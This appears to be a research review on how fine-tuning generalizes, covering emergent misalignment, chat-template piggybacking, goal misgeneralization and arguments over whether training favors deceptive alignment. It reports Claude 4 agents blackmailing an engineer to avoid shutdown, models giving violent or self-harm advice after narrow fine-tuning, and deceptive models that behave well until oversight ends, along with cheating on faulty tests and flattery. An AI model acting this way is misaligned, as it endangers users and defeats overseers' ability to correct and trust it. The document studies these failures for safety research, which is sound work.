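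The contrast is especially clear in the experiments with years. Qwen, trained on prompts that gave the year as 2025, kept its childish style when the year was 2026. Barzdukas and colleagues built three policies that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused all later ones. Training on questions labeled 2025 made the 2025 policy dominant, and further training on questions labeled 2026 made the 2026 policy dominant. Accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

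Barzdukas and colleagues describe their construction as deliberately simple and don't expect it to resemble failures that arise naturally. They also used only one learning rate for reinforcement learning in each experiment. Given how much the learning rate mattered for Qwen, a higher one might have removed the refusals that remained here.

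## Does a fine-tuned behavior spread or fade with distance from its training data?

Developers usually fine-tune a model to change how it does one task, but the change can affect its behavior well beyond that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a source of quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

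The effect depends on the apparent purpose of the examples as well as their content. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and co-authors found no such effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Among the models they tried, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

This is another case of underspecification. The training data contain no questions about boredom or money, so both "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" fit the data. The general rule may also be easier to learn. Zhao, Wu and colleagues cite evidence for this in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*: Anna Soligo and co-authors found that models reached broad misalignment more efficiently than narrow misalignment.

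Betley and a different group of co-authors later reported what they call "weird generalization", in which a narrow behavior in the fine-tuning data leads to a broader one. No single training example has to be harmful. Domingues and colleagues mention one case in which models were trained on innocuous facts that together imply a particular persona, and a separate experiment in which they were trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for badly played recorder music. Both kinds of data produced broad misalignment. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues treat weird generalization and emergent misalignment as examples of one problem, "fine-tuning spillover". These results suggest that fine-tuning even a very large model on a few new examples can change its behavior elsewhere.

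### Measuring distance in the base model

Li and colleagues agree that the bad behavior spreads, but argue that it weakens as prompts become less like the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned six models (14 to 32 billion parameters) on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and tested 12 combinations of model and dataset.

For test prompts, they started with 2,000 questions that real users had put to chatbots. Many of these leave little room for a harmful answer, so they first gave the questions to a model with instructions to be evil, and kept the 822 that drew clearly harmful replies. They then did the following:

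1. They ran each test prompt through the base model, in this case an ordinary chat model. They recorded its activations, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the network, at the end of the prompt in one of the middle layers.
2. They did the same for the training prompts and averaged the results to get a central point, the centroid.
3. They calculated the distance between each test prompt and the centroid.
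4. They gave the prompt to the fine-tuned model, and another language model scored the answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

The distance is

**distance = 1 − cos(prompt's activations, centroid)**

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a prompt that the base model represents much like the training data has a distance near 0.

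The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to their training data. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance increased and 0 would mean no trend. The correlation for the base models on the same prompts was −0.07, so the trend wasn't just a result of closer prompts leading any model to give worse answers.

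The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them into groups of at most 20, and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer with the best correlation for each setting, although many other layers showed the same trend. The automatic scores are noisy too. On 200 answers that people also rated, their rank correlation with the human scores was 0.60.

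Distance may also be confounded with how open-ended a prompt is. A request for advice gives a model more freedom than a request to translate a sentence, and so more opportunity to be harmful. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, so part of the trend there may reflect open-endedness. For insecure code, Li and colleagues found no strong relationship between open-endedness and distance, so open-endedness doesn't explain that trend.

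They also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content. They rewrote one medical example as a small program that returned the same bad advice, and insecure code as a user's question with an unsafe recommendation. When the training data was in code format, misalignment on ordinary chat questions dropped by an average of 52.5%. This suggests that the harmfulness of the content isn't the only thing that determines how far the behavior spreads. Format is apparently part of what makes two prompts similar to the model, and a chat about medicine has the same format as a chat about boredom.

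If fine-tuning has less effect on prompts further from its training data, the model's answers to those prompts should be closer to the base model's. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they scored only how evil the answers were. A model could stop being evil on distant prompts and still differ from its base model in other ways, such as the length of its answers.

### What else the base model predicts

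Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried to predict misalignment from activations recorded before the harmful fine-tuning. They measured each test prompt's activations along 150 random directions, instead of reducing them to a distance, and fitted a statistical model to predict from these measurements how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. On questions left out of the fitting, the statistical model accounted for 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores.

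These predictions were for individual questions, with 50 or 100 answers sampled for each, so the result is a better guide than the grouped correlation to how well one can predict behavior on a single question. It leaves at least half of the variation unexplained. The method also needs scores from a model that has already gone through the fine-tuning, because it is fitted to those scores.

Activations from the chat model and from the pretrained model, which had not been trained as an assistant, worked about equally well. This bears on a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training and lets older behavior return. If so, the pretrained and fine-tuned models should behave worst on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between the two models' behavior on their two larger sets of questions. So older behavior may contribute, but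 it doesn't explain most of the pattern.

Fine-tuning the same starting model on different narrow datasets did not give nearly the same scores on every question, so the starting model alone does not determine the scores. When training prompts and test prompts had more similar activations at their last word, fine-tuning tended to shift them in more similar directions. This resembles the correction formula for gradient descent, in which a training example has more effect on inputs that the network treats as similar to it.

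In most cases, misalignment on other topics also grew as training lowered the loss on the narrow dataset. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but they found no meaningful exception.

Even a small difference in the starting model can reverse the effect of fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of a model, saved at different points in its pretraining, were fine-tuned on insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction switched repeatedly from earlier to later copies. The researchers suspect that the internal representations that support this kind of generalization can suddenly break or recover.

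### Personas and distance

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment as the model adopting a persona. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, including malicious ones. An assistant that hands over insecure code without a warning resembles a malicious character, so training on such answers may strengthen that character in general. The model may then answer unrelated questions, such as ones about boredom or money, in the same character. This explains why educational framing prevents the effect, since a teacher who shows students flawed code is not malicious. It also explains how innocuous facts can cause broad changes if together they describe a particular person.

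Some evidence from inside the models supports this too. Researchers at OpenAI found features inside a model that they interpret as misaligned personas, and strengthening or weakening these features changed the model's behavior. Soligo and co-authors found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets shifted in nearly the same internal direction.

Li and colleagues object that whether fine-tuned models share a direction depends on the training data. In one model, Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, at −0.04. The version trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. If both versions had adopted the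 same evil persona, one would expect removing the insecure-code direction to lower the rate too.

The other test compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with base models prompted to play an evil character, either by a system prompt or by eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the rank correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure code.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
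|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Only fine-tuning consistently made answers less evil with distance from the training data. But the results of telling models to be evil vary so much that their average, −0.08, isn't very informative. In Olmo, these instructions produced the same trend as fine-tuning.

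A defender of the persona explanation could also reply that comparing a fine-tuned model with one instructed to be evil isn't quite fair. The instruction is present in every conversation, so its influence needn't fade on distant topics, but a persona acquired through fine-tuning might become active only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. Li and colleagues' results count against a complete switch to one evil character, but they could fit a partial or conditional persona.

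Distance between prompts also doesn't capture the content of the answers. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, and these copies showed almost no increase in misalignment. Because the prompts were identical, each test question was equally far from the training prompts for both copies. Distance may therefore help predict where a new behavior will appear, but the answers must determine what that behavior is. The persona explanation is about what the model learns from those answers, so the two explanations are partly about different things.

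### Behavior attached to the chat template

Zhao and colleagues found that much of the spread can depend on part of the input that users never see. Chat programs wrap each question in a template, which usually begins with standing instructions and a marker for the start of the user's turn. This opening is the same in every training example and every later conversation. Zhao and colleagues propose that the model learns to produce the new behavior in response to the opening, so the behavior appears whatever the question is. They call this "piggybacking" and relate it to simplicity bias and shortcuts, because responding to the opening doesn't require identifying the topic.

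Researchers fine-tuned models on wrong answers to financial questions and tested them on general ones. Another model scored each answer's alignment out of 100. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.7. Replacing ten small pieces of the template's opening with similar ones, such as different capitals or a different date, raised the average to 73.2. Making the same kind of change to the user's question instead lowered it slightly, to 36.7. Llama-3.1-8B's answers remained misaligned on average even when random words replaced the question.

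These changes might have restored good behavior only because they made the input look odd, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that left the text alone. As a transformer reads a prompt, it stores information about each word that it uses when processing later words. The researchers replaced the stored information for the opening with what the base model would have stored, and left everything else in the fine-tuned model unchanged. The score rose from 39.7 to 86.5 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 40.8 to 90.4 in Llama.

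The replacement also raised Llama's score on financial questions from 22.8 to 70.0, so even the bad financial advice it was supposed to learn depended partly on the opening. Qwen2.5-7B improved less on these questions, so its bad advice was probably tied more closely to finance.

Not every model depends on the opening in this way. Replacing it had no effect on Qwen3-8B, but replacing the end of the template, after the question, restored the model's alignment. The researchers speculate that Qwen3-8B's earlier training included more varied instructions, which made it less likely to rely on a fixed opening. When they removed the opening from training, misalignment could still emerge and appeared to depend on the end of the template instead.

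Harmless behaviors spread in the same way. Zhao and colleagues trained models to decline legal questions, search a database for medical ones, or refuse financial ones. They then repeated the training with a penalty on changes to the stored information about the template, a method they call token-regularized fine-tuning.

| Behavior taught on one topic | How often it appeared on other topics | With the penalty |
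|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | 68% | 20% |
| Searching a database | 52% | 29% |
| Refusing | 91% | 47% |

The penalty didn't reduce the behavior on the intended topic in any of these cases. The researchers also trained Llama to answer factual questions in one or two words, and its replies to general questions averaged 17 words. Restoring the base model's record of the opening raised this average to 253 words, while answers to factual questions stayed at about two. As in the first section's example of a medical model and a question about roses, Llama carried over the short style but could still write longer replies.

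Piggybacking alone would not make a behavior fade with distance, because the opening is identical for near and distant prompts. Zhao and colleagues accept that other parts of the prompt contribute, since some small changes to the question also restored good answers. The template may push the model toward the new behavior on every prompt, while the question strengthens or weakens that push. This would reconcile their results with the distance results, but neither group tested it.

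Distance from the training data seems to predict how behavior differs across subjects and types of request, but it works much less well for different versions of the same request. When Li and colleagues added random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a prompt, the evilness of the answers to a question varied by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. Distance barely predicted these changes, and it did little better for paraphrases. A direction that the researchers fitted to the evilness scores on the 822 prompts predicted the changes moderately well.

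### What a misalignment score leaves out

Most studies of emergent misalignment use the eight questions from the original experiment, or a slightly longer list, and report the share of answers that a language model judges to be misaligned. Domingues and colleagues warn that this share depends on the questions, the judge and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. It can also count a damaged model's mistakes as bad intentions.

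They built a test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fine-tuned model, they left out items on the same subject as its training data. They then compared the share of misaligned answers before fine-tuning, *r*, with the share after it, *r′*:

**shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)**

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

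Across 104 combinations of eight models and 13 datasets, scores on the usual eight questions tracked the overall size of the shift well (rank correlation 0.84), but were much worse at showing which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Discrimination rose by 0.18 in models trained on insecure code, but their average score on the eight questions was zero, so someone who used only those questions would have concluded that nothing had spread.

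The average shift also differed greatly between starting models, at 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left a large part of it unchanged, which may explain why it hardly shifted. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, with one set of training settings, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

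This makes it harder to settle the dispute about spread. The test excludes the subject of the training data but doesn't measure how far the remaining items are from it, and Li and colleagues scored general evilness instead of separate behaviors. Deception might spread further than dangerous advice, for example, and a single evilness score would not show the difference.

### Which good behavior carries over

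Developers want good behavior to spread beyond its training data, but sometimes it fades. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines one such failure in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models acted as autonomous agents with tools such as email, and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools.

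Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, so it treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story might. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. This suggests that safety training tied good behavior partly to the Claude character, which gives the persona explanation some support.

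The fallback here is different from the one in Li and colleagues' experiments. When the effects of training on insecure code fade, the model is still a chat model with safety training, but if the effects of safety training fade, it falls back on whatever it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas much like those in the tests, using transcripts in which it behaved well. They then measured how often it took the bad option, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

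| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

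Training on dilemmas similar to those in a test worked well on that test, provided the answers gave good reasons, but it did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

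The advice data look less like the test. In them, a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, without tools or a threat to its own future. Yet a small amount of this training did as well on the test as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, and it gave the best overall result in the audit. This would contradict the idea that effects fade with distance if distance were measured by outward resemblance. But Li and colleagues measured distance in a model's activations and Kutasov and colleagues did not, so their results can't be compared directly.

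The content of the answers mattered a great deal. To make the advice data, Claude drafted a response and then rewrote it to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19% instead of about 1%. As with the good answers in Domingues and colleagues' controls, the distance between prompts can't explain this difference, because the rewriting changed only the responses.

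Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the behavior the model would fall back on. They took a pretrained model and, before any chat training, trained it on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The model still hadn't fully taken on the Claude character, since its answers differed somewhat depending on whether it was asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

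Making the ordinary safety training more varied helped too. The researchers added tool descriptions and more elaborate standing instructions to chats about harmful requests, without changing the requests. The tools were never useful in these chats, but the model improved somewhat faster on the agent tests. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that format affects how far a behavior spreads, and the previous section's finding that models tend to keep track of conditions that vary in training.

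Despite these successes, Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover. Lindsey (2026), who works elsewhere in the same company, was less encouraging in December's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His team now wants to anticipate how training will affect alignment by using its methods for studying models' internal activity.

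## Can the prior alone predict how an AI system's goals carry over?

Several goals can explain the same good behavior in training, just as several rules can explain the same labels. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained an agent that started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

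They call this goal misgeneralization, and their definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behavior must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the behavior of an unoptimized policy. In symbols, the second condition is

**p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)**

where τ is the sequence of situations and actions, p_agent is its average probability over many possible goals, and p_device is its average probability over policies that don't optimize anything. An agent that blunders into the first obstacle meets only the first condition. Working out which goal an agent has from its behavior is also ambiguous. The CoinRun agent might have been running to the right or heading for the tall wall at the end, and it took further experiments to favor the first explanation.

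A program generated each training level, so the levels already varied, but the coin was always at the end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The agent needed more variety in a maze game where it had to find cheese in the top right corner. It kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

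Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when they were plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

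### Predicting an agent's goals from its training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when training can leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training mazes in which "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" conflict. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average, so training can accept it if α is no larger than ε.

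With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, for example, the corner-seeking agent passes. If the goals conflict in 90% of the mazes it meets later, and ignoring the cheese gives a loss above 0.5 in each of those, its average loss will exceed 0.45. The theorem shows that training *can* end with such an agent, but whether it does depends on the prior, which the theorem leaves out.

The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is to keep choosing the mazes where the agent does worst compared with the best possible agent. This shortfall is the agent's regret:

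**regret = best possible reward − the agent's reward**

An agent's regret in a maze is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within ε of zero, its reward will be within ε of the best possible on any mix of those mazes, whatever its prior. This guarantee assumes that developers can train the agent in mazes where the goals conflict and reward it correctly. In experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than training on randomly chosen mazes, but they didn't always prevent goal misgeneralization.

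In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. They trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained many of the agents a second time, with a different object. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

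The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

To predict these preferences from training alone, they treated an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises those values until the goal object reaches a target:

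**change in a feature's value = (target − goal object's current value) × the feature's share**

Salient features, meaning those the network picks up easily, get larger shares of each increase. For example, suppose the target is 5, and shape gets four fifths of each increase and color gets one fifth.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 4 | 0 |
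| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |

In the last row, red is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 4 points. Red gets stronger, and the ring ends up with less value than it would have had on its own. Crosses keep their value because nothing in the second stage penalizes them. The agent now values a red cross at 5.8 and a red ring at 5, and given both, it would choose the red cross, its old goal, about 69% of the time. Brown and Young also saw old values persist, repeated features grow stronger, and existing values hold back new ones in real agents.

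Their full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the simpler models did. A version that ignored the first stage did clearly worse, while a version that ignored only the order of the stages did almost as well.

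This is good evidence that goals can be predicted, but a general preference for simplicity was not enough to predict them. Brown and Young had to know what each agent had trained on, and they estimated the salience of each feature from the behavior of similar agents. They tested only one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, and trained each agent only once.

Salience doesn't carry over reliably between experiments either. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young's newer agents also learned to move through mazes from pictures, but shape usually influenced them more than color. The particular colors and shapes may explain the difference, but someone who assumed that color is always the simpler cue would have been wrong about most of Brown and Young's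 agents.

### The argument that simplicity favors deception

Some researchers use simplicity to predict the goals of much more capable systems. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that training will probably favor deceptively aligned models. Such a model has a long-term goal that its developers didn't intend, and it behaves well in training so it can pursue that goal later. It looks the same in training as a model that has the intended goal, so which one results depends on what training favors among models that behave alike.

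The version of the argument based on simplicity has these premises:

1. Training covers so many situations that every successful model fully understands what its developers want. It has already corrected mistakes like running past the coin.
2. Successful models have essentially the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so any difference in complexity comes from their goals.
3. A model with the intended goal has to contain a full description of that goal, or a reliable way of finding out what the developers want.
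4. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one such as collecting gold coins. It doesn't need to store instructions for behaving well, because it can work out while running that good behavior serves its goal.
5. Training favors the model whose algorithm takes the least code to write down.

So making the intended goal more complex makes an aligned model more complex but leaves the simplest deceptive model unchanged. If the goal is complex enough, the deceptive model is simpler than the aligned one.

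Hubinger accepts that a preference for *fast* algorithms would work against deception, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning before it acts. But he doubts this will help much. In a translation experiment he cites, networks just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. He takes this to suggest that developers who want capable models will move away from a strong preference for speed.

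Hubinger also gives an argument for the case where the result depends on the path training takes. As a model learns about its own training, it may come to know more about what its developers want than its current goals reflect. Making those goals long-term would immediately give the model a reason to use everything it knows about what the developers reward. He thinks this is a smaller change than giving the model exactly the right goal.

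The importance of the simplicity argument depends on how much simpler the misaligned model is than the aligned one. Hubinger describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", and says it is unclear how many. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, as in the first section's odds calculation, a 10-bit disadvantage means odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the aligned model. Developers might overcome that by training many models, if they could recognize the aligned one, but a 10,000-bit disadvantage would require a very different kind of training.

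### How much simplicity a deceptive goal would save

In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith objects that "simple" can mean several things here. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm. People also sometimes call a possibility simple merely because it has a high prior probability. In that sense "simpler" just means "more likely", so it can't be a reason to think something is likely.

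People can adopt this last meaning without noticing when they count goals. There may be far more goals that lead to deception than don't, but that doesn't make any particular deceptive model simple. A count can predict what training will produce only after someone weights each possibility by how strongly training favors it, and the argument was supposed to supply those weights.

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a deceptive goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so leaving out honesty would save at most one millionth of the model. But a deceptive model can't leave it out, since it has to understand honesty to appear honest. It could save parameters only in the part that turns a concept it already has into a goal.

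The simplicity advantage of a deceptive goal could be very small. If a trillion-parameter model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify each one. At one parameter per bit, the simplest deceptive goal would need at most about 50 fewer parameters than an ordinary aligned one, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Reasoning about when to deceive might need extra parameters, which would reduce or reverse the advantage.

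Carlsmith concludes that the advantage of simpler goals is probably very small, but that depends on why training favors simplicity. The reason he finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters for other uses. If so, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion should hardly matter. But if each bit halves the prior probability, saving 50 bits gives odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a million billion to 1. The same estimate can therefore make the advantage negligible or overwhelming. Mingard and colleagues' evidence for a steep prior comes from small networks and image classifiers, so we can't infer from it how steep the prior is for the goals of a large language model.

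Code length also has the problem that it depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the length of any program by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Theorists often ignore this constant, but Carlsmith doubts that this is always safe. If the translator takes thousands of bits, changing the language could easily reverse an advantage of 50 bits.

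Carlsmith also points out that if training strongly favored the simplest long-term goal and nothing else mattered, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, if that were the simplest goal available. Most people who worry about deception expect a goal more closely related to training. If they are right, predicting the goal requires knowing what the model was trained on as well as which goals are simple.

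### The reply that simplicity is good news

Nora Belrose draws the opposite conclusion from the same bias. She considers a goal internalized if the model keeps pursuing it in new situations, which depends on how networks generalize. Networks favor simple functions, which she takes to mean roughly "low frequency" ones, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. She sees no reason to expect this bias to favor deception and thinks it is probably good for alignment.

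Some much less optimistic people also treat this as a question about generalization. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes one main difficulty as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in situations nobody can check.

Belrose and Hubinger disagree partly because they measure simplicity differently. A policy of behaving well until human oversight ends takes little code, since it could be a single "if" statement added to a capable planner. But it may require a large change in behavior after a small change in the input, which would make it complex by Belrose's measure. Parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, also takes little code to compute, but flipping any one bit changes the answer.

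Smoothness alone isn't enough to predict whether a system's goals carry over, though. A network might represent supervised and unsupervised situations very differently, even if the inputs look similar to a person. Its behavior could then differ between the two while still changing gradually across its internal representations. A conditional policy can also survive a lot of training, as it did in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments, where the model kept refusing under tags that training never covered.

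A smooth function can also have the wrong goal. "Run right" seems at least as smooth as "go to the coin", and both led to the same place in CoinRun's training levels. Belrose's argument is therefore stronger against sudden betrayal than against ordinary goal misgeneralization. If human raters reward agreeable answers more than sincere ones, the simplest function that fits their ratings may produce flattery, much as the skin-cancer classifier fitted its labels by using surgical ink.

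### Whether the order of learning prevents deception

Another reply depends less on simplicity. A deceptive model needs to have goals, pursue them beyond the current training episode, understand what its developers want, and know that it is in training. According to this reply, ordinary language-model training is unlikely to produce these traits in the dangerous order.

Pretraining on text teaches a model what people mean by helpfulness and honesty, but does little to encourage long-term goals, because it scores each predicted word separately. By the time fine-tuning rewards the pursuit of goals, the model already has the concepts the developers care about, so making one of them its goal should be easier than building a substitute. Gradient descent also improves performance in small local steps, and a slightly longer-term goal wouldn't help a model that doesn't know it is in training. If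 a model did know this but had only short-term goals, the knowledge wouldn't make it deceptive.

Hubinger agrees with part of this. He thought pretraining alone probably wouldn't produce deception, because predicting text is a simple objective. But he expected fine-tuning on something as complicated as human approval to be riskier, and agents that act in the world to become aware of their situation quite early. Developers now commonly follow pretraining with several stages of reinforcement learning, so an argument about pretraining covers less of the training process than it once did.

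The claim about order also depends on how well the feedback separates the intended goal from its substitutes. If a model understands honesty but earns more reward for pleasing its raters, learning the concept first won't make honesty its goal. The reply is a reason to think deception is less likely when training starts with text and moves on to short tasks with accurate feedback. It is a weaker reason when training uses long tasks with rewards that a model can exploit.

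### Do capabilities carry over further than values?

*A central AI alignment problem* argues that capabilities generalize better than alignment does, and calls this one of the central technical challenges. So even if simplicity helps a model stay competent in new situations, it may not help the model stay well-behaved to the same degree. Two reasons to expect this difference concern feedback.

General ability improves performance on almost any training task, even a badly designed one. Programming exercises with faulty tests will still teach a model much about programming, and finding a way around the tests also takes some skill. But the same exercises could also teach it to cheat. Good values improve a model's score only when the feedback rewards them accurately, and some good behavior, such as telling a rater something unwelcome, may lower the score.

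The world also corrects mistaken beliefs. A model that multiplies incorrectly will get impossible results from its programs, so it has a reason to fix the error whatever its goals are. A model with a slight taste for flattery gets no such signal. If it examines its values, it judges them by those same values, so it may keep the flaw. A preference for simple functions doesn't give it an outside standard for deciding which value to drop.

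The best reply is that values may be easier to learn than this suggests. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Reward models, which learn to score answers as people would, are often much smaller and easier to train than the models whose answers they score. If judging is the easier skill, it might also hold up better in unfamiliar situations.

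This supports Carlsmith's point that representing human values needn't add much complexity. However, it concerns what a model can judge, and the worry is about what the model does. Hubinger's deceptive model can judge outcomes well by its developers' standards without making those standards its goal. A full answer to the worry would have to show that training reliably connects a model's judgment to its actions, including where the feedback is missing or wrong.

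CoinRun shows that an agent can keep its skill in new settings without keeping the intended goal, but it doesn't show that this always happens. Moving a few coins during training largely fixed the goal, and the agent's skill had also depended on training with varied levels. In both cases, the agent carried over what the training data had required.

### Comparing the prior with the training data

CoinRun also shows which predictions different kinds of knowledge allow. Suppose someone has to predict what the agent will do when the coin is in the middle of the level.

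| What they know | What they can predict |
|---|---|
| Networks favor simple rules | Very little, without specific goals to compare |
| The coin was always at the far right in training | The agent might go for the coin or for the end |
| The coin was always at the far right, and "run right" is easier for this network to learn | The agent will probably run past the coin |
| The coin was somewhere else in 2% of levels | The agent is much more likely to go for the coin |

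The last two rows have the same network and prior, but a small change in the data reverses the prediction. For this reason, knowing the data is often more useful than knowing the prior. Developers can see from the data which goals training never separated, and they can usually change the data more easily than the prior. But when two goals fit the data equally well, no one can predict from the data alone which one the agent will learn.

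Even a complete record of the training data might not be enough to predict how a system's goals carry over. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. The transformers that learned two ways of sorting the same lists are an example. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard tests can't give enough assurance about the safety of widely used general systems. They want researchers to study how structure in the data produces structure inside the model.

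The prior and the data are also harder to separate for a language model. Mingard and colleagues measured the prior of a network with random weights. When a developer fine-tunes a language model, the relevant prior is what the model favors at the start of fine-tuning, and most of that comes from the text it was already trained on. A concept that would take pages of code to define from scratch may be easy for the model to use because it appeared in millions of sentences in that text.

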